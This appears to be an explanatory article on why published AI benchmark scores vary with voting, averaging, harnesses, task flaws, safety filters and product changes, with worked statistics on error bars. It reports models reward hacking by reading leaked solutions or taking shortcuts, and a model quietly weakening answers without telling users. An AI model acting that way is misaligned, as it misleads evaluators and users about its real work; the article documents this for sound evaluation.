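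xAI did disclose the vote, but the comparison was unfair because rival models would probably have gained from voting too. The announcement also told users to press a "Think" button to use Grok 3's reasoning, with no mention of a way to get 64 answers and a vote. It gave 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on the programming test LiveCodeBench without naming a rule for either. The programming score can hardly come from a simple vote.

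In July 2025, xAI gave the Grok 4 setup that used more computation its own name, Grok 4 Heavy, so readers could see that the two scores belonged to different systems. Grok 4 Heavy has several agents work on each problem. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports 38.6% for Grok 4 with tools and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy.

Anthropic used best-of-n in the same period, under the name "parallel test-time compute". *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA using as much compute as 256 separate attempts, each with up to 64,000 thinking tokens. A model trained to score answers picked the final one, and this method kept improving results as attempts were added, even after majority voting had levelled off. If every attempt used its full thinking budget, each question would take 16.4 million tokens and cost about $246 at the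 model's price of $15 per million output tokens, although Claude generally used less. Anthropic said the released model did not offer this method.

Anthropic published two scores for each of its Claude 4 models on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per repair, Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. Their "high compute" scores were 79.4% and 80.2%. For these, the models made several attempts at each repair, and Anthropic discarded those that broke the project's visible tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. According to *Introducing Claude 4*, this process did not use the hidden tests that decide the score, so the higher scores are best-of-n results, not pass@k.

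Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* called the presentation "arguably misleading" because users could not get the version with the higher scores. Customers could have copied part of the method by running several attempts and discarding those that failed visible tests. But the scoring model was internal to Anthropic, and the announcement doesn't give the number of attempts it chose from. Anthropic also published the single-attempt scores, so readers could at least see that the extra attempts and selection added about seven points.

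### Averages and best scores in current releases

OpenAI's release table for GPT-6 Astra uses single-attempt scores for SRE-Bench. Averaging over runs also seems to be common. For example, Claude Fable 5's 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified is an average over five trials, according to Agentpedia, a secondary source.

OpenAI's GPQA-Diamond scores also look like averages:

| Model | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|
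| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% |

Each of the 198 questions is worth about half a percentage point, so a single run can produce a score of 93.4% or 93.9% but not 93.7%. Only Astra's score matches a whole number of correct answers. The other five scores are almost certainly averages over several runs, but the table doesn't give the number of runs or a margin of error.

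OpenAI's rule of reporting "the maximum at any effort" brings back some of the luck that averaging removes. If a model is equally good at five effort levels, and each run's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.2 points too high on average.

### The margin of error

Suppose a model answers *n* separate questions once each and gets a share *s* of them right. Statisticians measure the typical size of the error in *s* by its *standard error*:

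*SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)*.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above. If a tester repeated the test many times, with new questions each time, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error beside every score.

A score of 77% on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of 3.0 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 83%. This interval covers the 74% to 80% range that Epoch AI found when it tested gpt-oss with different prompts. Epoch AI saw a similar spread when it repeated the test with nothing changed. Testers usually run this benchmark 8 to 32 times and average the results.

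The standard error formula is unreliable for scores near 100%. It gives zero when a model answers all 198 questions correctly, but a model with a true success rate of 98.5% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

A small benchmark also makes inflated scores hard to detect. Epoch AI found that developers' own GPQA scores matched its results, but only in the sense that no difference was larger than chance could explain. This is good evidence against very large exaggerations, but a developer with a score near 77% could probably have gained five or six points from voting without failing the check.

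### More runs or more questions

Miller separates the luck in a score into two parts. A model may get an unusually easy or hard set of questions, and it may have a good or bad day on the questions it gets. If *x* is the model's true success rate on a question, *σ²* is the variance of a single answer around that rate, and the model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, the variance of the score is

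*(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n*,

where *E* stands for the average over questions. Running the test more often reduces only the second term, while adding questions reduces both.

In one of Miller's examples, the true success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Then Var(*x*) is 1/12 and E[*σ²*] is 1/6, which gives these intervals:

| Questions | Runs | Total answers | 95% interval, in points |
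|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 198 | ± 7.0 |
| 198 | 4 | 792 | ± 4.9 |
| 792 | 1 | 792 | ± 3.5 |
| 198 | 16 | 3,168 | ± 4.3 |
| 3,168 | 1 | 3,168 | ± 1.7 |

Repeating the same 198 questions can't narrow the interval below about ±4 points, no matter how many runs there are. Treating the 3,168 answers from sixteen runs as answers to separate questions would give an interval of ±1.7 points, less than half the correct width.

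Related questions cause the same problem. MGSM, for example, contains 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, and a model that fails a question in French is likely to fail it in German. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's answers nearly repeatable, but Miller advises against it as a way to reduce error. On a true-or-false question answered in one word, a model at zero temperature always gives its likelier answer, as a majority vote over unlimited attempts would. In the example above, each question would then count as entirely right or wrong, and the interval would be as wide as after one ordinary run. Zero temperature can also change the average score, which rises from 67% to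 75% if success rates on the questions are spread evenly between one third and 100%.

### Comparing two models question by question

If all a reader has is two scores, the standard error of the difference is

*√(SE*A*² + SE*B*²)*.

GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5 by 3.4 points on GPQA-Diamond. If each score comes from a single run, the margin of error on that lead is about 4.6 points either way, so the lead could be due to chance. Averaging over several runs would narrow the margin somewhat.

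A tester who has the individual answers can compare two models more precisely than one who has only their total scores, because the models usually get many of the same questions right or wrong. Suppose model A answers 160 of 198 questions correctly and model B answers 150. Both are right on 145 questions, only A on 15, only B on 5, and neither on 33. A leads by 5.1 percentage points.

The formula for two separate scores gives an interval from −3.1 to 13.2 points, which includes zero. A *paired comparison* gives each question a difference of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average difference is 2.2 points instead of 4.1, because the luck of drawing easy or hard questions affects both models and largely cancels out. The interval now runs from 0.7 to 9.4 points, so A's lead is unlikely to be chance.

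Miller expresses the gain in terms of the correlation *r* between the two models' scores on individual questions:

*SE*paired* = √(SE*A*² + SE*B*² − 2r × SE*A* × SE*B*)*.

A larger *r* gives a smaller error. In a fictional example with three benchmarks, one model leads its rival by 2.5 points on the first and trails by about three points on each of the other two. A buyer who counted wins would choose the rival. But in the paired comparison, only the 2.5-point lead is statistically significant, partly because that benchmark has 5,000 questions.

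Pairing can't fully make up for a small benchmark. Miller calculates that for a paired test on 198 questions, the number in GPQA-Diamond, to detect a true difference 80% of the time, the difference must be at least 13.2 points with one attempt per question or 7.5 with ten. An arithmetic slip makes these figures slightly too high. With the stated correlation of 0.5, the formula gives about 12.9 and 6.8 points. Either way, most gaps between leading models on GPQA-Diamond are too small for such a test to detect reliably. Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions.

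### NIST's statistical models

The intervals above treat a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones, but some readers only want to know how well a model does on the benchmark itself. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on the fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on all potential questions like them *generalized accuracy*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report as NIST AI 800-3.

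For benchmark accuracy, the usual formula gives intervals that are too wide, because it allows for chance in the choice of questions even though the questions are fixed. In Epoch AI's comparison of prompts, for example, every setup used the same 198 questions, so chance could affect only the answers, and the proper margin is narrower than six points. For generalized accuracy, the usual formula is valid, but more runs per question or a statistical model can give a more precise estimate. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

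The report's main proposal is to use *generalized linear mixed models*, a standard method in other fields that AI evaluators seldom use. A simple version assumes that the probability *p* of a right answer depends on the AI model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

*log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d*.

The question difficulties follow a bell curve centered on zero. An AI model with an ability of 1.2 would have a 77% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty and a 31% chance on one with a difficulty of 2. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it uses every AI model's answers to estimate how hard each question is.

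Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a reasoning test) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual test of knowledge). NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares three estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. All three methods gave similar scores, but the simple average gave the widest intervals, a method that makes full use of repeated runs gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

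The extra precision depends on further assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but it is harder to check whether a benchmark's questions represent any larger set, since people wrote and selected them for a purpose. If the questions aren't representative, a narrow interval for generalized accuracy may be far from the model's accuracy on a user's own questions.

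The method also estimates how difficult the questions are. In GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, but the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. An unexpected difficulty estimate can also help testers find a faulty question.

Mixed models can also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models tended to repeat the same right or wrong answer to a penguin question, but their answers to the same logic question varied more. Voting should therefore change more answers on the logic questions.

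## How do tools, software and task selection change a score?

Repeating a test makes the score steadier but can't correct for differences in the software around the model or in the choice of tasks. The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, mostly real bugs in open-source Python projects. It was a standard entry in model release tables from August 2024 until early 2026, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each ran it differently, and Anthropic changed its setup several times.

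### One bug fix, step by step

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django's login function queried the database even when there was no username to look up. The developers fixed this with two lines that end the function early if the username or password is missing.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the setup for such a task. Epoch AI creates an isolated Linux environment with the project's code as it stood before the fix. It blocks network access and deletes the later version history so the model can't look up the answer. The prompt contains the bug report, lists the available tools and the token budget, and tells the model not to change the project's tests because they will grade the solution. Without that instruction, a model could rename a function while tidying up the code and fail even though its fix works.

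The model then takes one action at a time, such as searching the code for the login function, and after each action the harness returns the result and the remaining budget. Epoch AI gives the model a command line and two file-editing tools. Because the model re-reads the earlier steps each time, its total token use grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 50 steps processes about 2.6 million tokens and a run of 100 steps about 10 million. Epoch AI stops a run after 2 million new tokens or 20 million re-read ones, and grades the code as it stands.

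Finally, the harness runs the tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Another tester could reasonably choose differently at almost every step. SWE-bench has a "bash only" ranking, in which every model gets a command line and no other tools. SWE-agent, an older harness, provides a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks for errors and a search tool. Some harnesses produce several solutions and pick one, which turns a single-attempt score into a best-of-n score.

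### How far the harness moves a score

Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, but doesn't specify whether these are relative changes or percentage points. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports them as percentage points and describes a chart in which the two models' scores range from about 55% to 72% across three harnesses. If that is right, the largest changes from switching harnesses exceeded the six-point rise in the best published score over the six months to February 2026.

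Epoch AI's earlier review of the benchmark doesn't contain these two figures, but it has other examples with both scores. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, put the gain from a good harness at up to 20% and list three cases:

| Model | Lower score | Higher score | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 70.2%, custom harness | 7.9 |
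| GPT-4o | 23%, SWE-agent | 33.2%, Agentless | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 33%, Epoch AI's tools | 57.6%, Agentless | 24.6 |

The DeepSeek gap is larger than 20 points, but it is the least reliable of the three. Epoch AI measured the lower score and DeepSeek reported the higher one, so the two evaluations may have differed in more than the harness.

Harnesses affect scores partly because some models often failed to call Epoch AI's tools correctly, and the attempt counted as a failure whether or not the model could have fixed the bug. Developers also tune their models for some harnesses more than others. Epoch AI says the harness matters most for weaker models, so the 2025 figures probably overstate its effect on today's best ones. But harness changes still mattered in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits together. Scores improved significantly,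 and Epoch AI had to retest the key models because the old results were no longer comparable.

Even the interface the harness uses to send requests to the model can change a score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a customer-service test.

### SWE-bench Verified by release

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, created because many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had three software developers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set with the Agentless harness, twice the same model's score on the original set.

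Developers then ran the 500 tasks in these ways:

| Release | Tasks | Tools | Thinking | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor, planning tool | – | – |
| Claude 4 | 500 | Command line, file editor | Off | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4 | Apparently off | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | – | On | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | 500 | – | On, maximum effort | 5 |
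| OpenAI, from o3-mini on | 477 | – | – | 4, where stated |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool, submit tool | – | 10 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | Command line, file tool | – | 15 |

Epoch AI gives the same task counts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Anthropic's later releases. Another difference is that Meta repaired the tests for three broken tasks, following Google's method for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

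The missing tasks probably have little effect on the score. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 because they wouldn't run reliably on its systems. A score of 75% on the other 477 would correspond to anything from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing ones. The actual effect seems to be much smaller than that range. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for the same reason, and calculates that doing so would move GPT-5 mini's score on the public ranking from 59.9% to 59.8%.

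The number of runs also matters little. For a model scoring near 80%, random variation in its answers gives the average of five runs a standard error of at most 0.8 points. With 25 runs, the maximum falls to 0.4 points.

Turning thinking on and removing a planning tool can change a model's score, and release tables don't separate these effects from improvements in the model. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 listed its score beside those of older Claude models and rivals, although only Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in that table shared a setup. Setups also changed on the AIME mathematics competition, where OpenAI used a vote among 64 answers for o1 and among eight for o3. By GPT-5, it seems to have dropped the vote and added tools.

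### Why OpenAI stopped using it

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. It cited faulty tests and leaked answers (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In one task from the code checker Pylint, the tests load a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

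The audit looked only at hard tasks, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated from a smaller check.

The second problem is that models had seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks for up to 15 turns each, and all three could reproduce official fixes or exact details of the task descriptions. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line Django fix when given a fragment of the bug report. Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and fix for another Django task when given only the task's number.

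Leaked answers and faulty tests make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the official solution can supply the names that an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned a setting that is described in Django's release notes but not in the task.

This casts doubt on the highest scores. A model that failed every flawed task could score at most 83.6%. If Anthropic used the original tests, Claude Fable 5's score of 95.0% means it passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed tasks in an average run. Either the flaws were less of an obstacle than OpenAI thought or the model relied partly on memory, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

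OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder leaks. But Sun and colleagues later showed that the standard version of the benchmark often left the official fix in the project's history.

### The coding tables of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released new models in the first three days of September 2026, and all four had a score on DeepSWE, a benchmark that avoids some of the faults of SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks were written from scratch instead of copied from public fixes, and its tests check how the program behaves without requiring a particular implementation.

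The choice of tasks also changed the gap between models. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that the leading models had scored close together on SWE-Bench Pro, but GPT-5.5 led by sixteen points on DeepSWE when it came out in May.

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, collected the September launch scores. They suggest that Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic the worst of the four. Independent tests of the same models put Anthropic first:

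| Model | DeepSWE, launch score | Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | Epoch AI's software engineering index | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | About 67 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 67 | 164 | Second |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | – | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 70 | 167 | First, 38.8% |

The third column comes from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested each model in its developer's own coding product. The fourth comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The last comes from Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which used private code licensed from companies. Models are unlikely to have seen this code in training, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, with eight attempts at each, so its ranking is weak evidence by itself.

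The top three DeepSWE scores are too close to rank. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) shares a June leaderboard with a margin of error of four points for Claude Fable 5 and six for GPT-5.5. With margins like these, even Muse Spark's eight-point lead over Fable 5.1 is close to the largest gap that chance could plausibly produce.

The four scores also come from different tests of different systems. Meta ran Muse Spark at its max setting in mini-SWE-agent, the simple harness behind SWE-bench's bash-only ranking, according to the developer site Tenten. Meta copied its rivals' scores from the public DeepSWE leaderboard. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (Meta, 2026) acknowledges that customers couldn't use the max setting on launch day because Meta was still testing its safety. Meta's table compared the 75.4% with scores for GPT-5.6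 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but not Fable 5.1 or Astra.

Copying a published score is often sensible, since the model's developer or the benchmark's authors may know better how to run the test. But it means two tables with the same number may report a single measurement. Google took Opus 5's 75.4% on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0 from Anthropic's announcement. Several rows in OpenAI's Astra table exactly match Anthropic's figures for rival models, which Marie considers strong evidence of copying.

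Where companies reported different numbers for the same model, the gaps could be enormous:

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, both rivals scored about twice as high or more in Meta's table as in the other company's table, so Meta didn't simply put its competitors at a disadvantage. The two companies probably used different versions of the test or different scoring rules. Comparing one model's score from Meta's table with another model's score from the other table would be meaningless.

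### What counts as a success

Tests can be too lenient as well as too strict. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed solutions that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects, which supply 95 of its 500 tasks. Brand and Denain mention that the benchmark runs only the test files that the official fix touched, and that some passing solutions broke something else when other researchers ran a project's full tests.

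Some benchmarks use a second model to grade answers or simulate a user, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of that model can have a sizable effect on the score. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the second model judges whether each answer is right. On tau-bench, it plays the customer, so a different model can make the conversation easier or harder. Scores also depend on what the judges look for. On AA-Briefcase, the office-work test, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on quality of analysis but did worse on presentation, where Sol still led every model.

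Testers also have to decide how to handle *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the intended work. The Decoder describes a simple case in which IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model, beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench by reading solutions in the projects' later history, which someone had left in the test environment. The model attracted considerable attention before a developer noticed the mistake.

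A model's time horizon is the length of task it can handle, measured in human working time. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours when every success counted. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from shortcuts, known as reward hacking, and excluding those from the same set of answers lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

The lower figure is better evidence of useful ability, because someone who hands over a day's work wants the work done. It could still be too low, since a model that took a shortcut might have completed the task honestly without it. Removing the shortcut and running the task again would show whether the model could, but this takes more work than reclassifying old runs. At a minimum, a tester can publish both figures and explain which successes it excluded, as OpenAI recommends.

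### Whose harness to use

Evaluators can run every model in the same harness for a controlled comparison, or use each developer's own harness to compare the models' strongest setups. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) chose a shared harness for its public dashboard. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, every model runs in Terminus-2, which offers a command line and no specialised tools.

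Nearly every coding model can use a command line, so a plain command-line harness is less likely to favour one developer's models. Developers can also prepare their models for unfamiliar harnesses, as Meta did by training Muse Spark 1.3 in many different ones.

If developers tune their own harness to a benchmark, the gain may disappear on other work. Developers also don't always test with the harness they sell. Anthropic tested Claude 4 on SWE-bench in a harness with only a command line and a file editor, and Meta tested Muse Spark on DeepSWE in mini-SWE-agent, while their customers use Claude Code and Muse Code. A score from a developer's private test setup can therefore be a poor basis for comparing models, because the software differs between them, and a poor measure of the product on sale. Artificial Analysis' coding index comes closer to what customers get because it tests the products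 themselves.

Epoch AI now uses both approaches on SWE-bench Verified. It generally runs models in its own simple loop, and it adds some results from Claude Code and Codex. Having both scores for a model is more useful than having either alone, because comparing them can show the effect of the developer's product. If a model trails in the shared harness but leads in its developer's product, the product probably accounts for much of the lead, and a company that builds its own software around the model shouldn't expect the same advantage.

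## What can outsiders know about the configuration behind a closed model's score?

A tester who builds a harness knows its prompts, tools and limits, but learns little about what happens to requests sent to a closed model on the developer's servers. The service may add instructions, pass the request to another model, or generate several answers and return one. The developer can change any of this without changing the model's name.

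### What a customer can set and see

Software usually accesses a closed model through an *API*, an interface for sending it requests. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code add their own settings.

| Part of the configuration | What a customer can set or see | How it can change a score |
|---|---|---|
| Version name | Can choose it, but the safeguards behind it may change | Results from different months may come from different systems |
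| Effort level | Can choose any level on sale | The developer may test at a level that isn't on sale |
| Tokens billed | Can see the number | A higher count usually means more thinking, but not what kind |
| Hidden reasoning | Often sees only a summary, or nothing | A right answer may come from memory or a shortcut |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | Writes it in the API, but not in the developer's products | One added line can make the model worse at a task |
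| Routing between models | Sees it only if the service reports it | A weaker model may answer |
| Safety filters | Sees refusals, but not the exact rules | Blocked questions may count as wrong |
| Parallel sampling | Usually can't see it | The service may combine or choose among many answers |
| Updates | Learns of them if the developer announces them | A later test may not reproduce an earlier score |

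The launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 gave outsiders a rare look at how such settings affect published scores. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the launch page and found that several scores had changed within hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher score came from a reasoning level that Sol's customers can't buy, and that the score might go back to 5.5%. A later note on OpenAI's page, apparently about the same test, instead attributes the gap to a limit on turns.

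Other numbers moved back and forth. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% and returned to 4.2% by the next day. Not every change favoured OpenAI, since two Claude models gained between one and two points on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. That could explain the small changes, but a hallucination rate that halves and then doubles needs a more specific explanation. Two Stanford researchers pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of questions, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the change could be chance.

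### Safety filters and fallback models

Filters can determine whether the model being tested answers a request, as they did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Automated classifiers screened every request for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. The API refused flagged requests unless the tester had chosen to send them to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code switched to Opus automatically, and testers could find the switch only in a separate log.

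*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores that the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 on GPQA-Diamond. Fable scored 93.18% when Opus answered the questions that a filter blocked, which put it in second place, and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong, which put it in 94th. The difference is about 75 of the 198 questions. Neither score measures Fable's own knowledge of science, because the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one mostly reflects the filter. A company that needs a model for biology would still want to know both.

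Testers can at least notice a refusal. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 would also weaken its answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. A tester who missed that paragraph would have recorded the weakened answers as the model's best work. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised two days after the release and promised to make these cases visible by sending these requests to Opus 4.8.

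Anthropic kept changing Fable 5's filters without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a new classifier, in use from July 1, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and sends them to Opus 4.8. Arena, the leaderboard based on people's votes, then recalculated Fable 5's scores in four categories, including coding, using only votes cast since July 1. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* doesn't give the reason, but the date matches the new classifier's start date. Anthropic also updated its biology classifier on August 6, so a GPQA-Diamond score from June may not describe the Fable 5 that customers used in September.

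### Changes to a product

A product can get worse while the model behind it stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, to shorten waiting times. It told users about the change, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed it on April 7.
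- On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, so the model forgot why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in its final reply. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

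A benchmark run through the API would have missed all three, because they affected only Anthropic's products and its toolkit for building agents. Even a test in Claude Code would probably have missed the bug, since benchmark runs rarely sit idle for an hour. Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce the complaints at first. But a tester who used Claude Code's default settings in late March would have measured Opus 4.6 at medium effort, and could easily have compared the result with a February score at high effort.

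### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

Developers sometimes announce a model's scores months before anyone can use it, and keep changing the model in the meantime. OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. ARC Prize tested both versions on the same 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1:

| System | Tested | Score | Samples per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
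| o3-preview, low compute | December 2024 | 75.7% | 6 | 335,000 |
| o3-preview, high compute | December 2024 | 87.5% | 1,024 | 57 million |
| Released o3, low effort | April 2025 | 41% | – | – |
| Released o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | – | – |
| Released o3, high effort | By June 2025 | 60.8% | – | – |

The figures for the preview come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). They work out to about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so the extra computation went into more samples, not longer ones. OpenAI had told ARC Prize to set the number of samples separately from the reasoning effort. ARC Prize assumes the system used some form of voting to turn 1,024 samples into an answer, but notes that the labs don't disclose their methods.

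Even the cost of these runs is uncertain, because OpenAI never sold the preview. In mid-2025, ARC Prize estimated that the low-compute run cost about $200 per puzzle, apparently based on the price of OpenAI's o1-pro. It later used o3-pro's price instead and got $26, which lowers the estimate from 400 times the cost of the released o3 at high effort to about 50 times.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed between the o3 preview and the released o3. The released o3 was a different model with less computation available, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It could also process images, which the preview could not. The preview's training had included 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, while OpenAI didn't train the released model directly on ARC-AGI. Because these all changed at once, outsiders can't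 tell how much each difference contributed to the lower score.

In April, ARC Prize also tested the released model at high effort, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It solved 82% of those, which could have been mistaken for proof that it matched the preview. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because there were too few answers. It also found that the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier, so the 82% was probably too high.

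The gap was also large on FrontierMath. OpenAI had claimed about 25% in December, but Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released model (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computation, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290. With sets of that size, chance explains a gap of about seven points at most, so the problems alone could account for the difference only if OpenAI's were easier.

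Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. That is a good reason to change a model, but the December score therefore described a system that customers never got. OpenAI's December chart had also included a second, lower score close to Epoch AI's result, according to a news report on BusinessGhana. That score was more useful to readers than the 25% figure.

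### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025, Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high rank on LMArena (now Arena). The version on the leaderboard was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the downloadable model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

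LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised for human preference. Meta replied that it experiments with many variants. The rules didn't forbid custom versions, and Meta had used the word "experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges. But readers couldn't tell from that word that the score belonged to a different model from the downloadable one. The downloadable version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, when LMArena tested it. Meta denied inflating its scores, but Forlini recalls that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

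### Private variants and the "Leaderboard Illusion"

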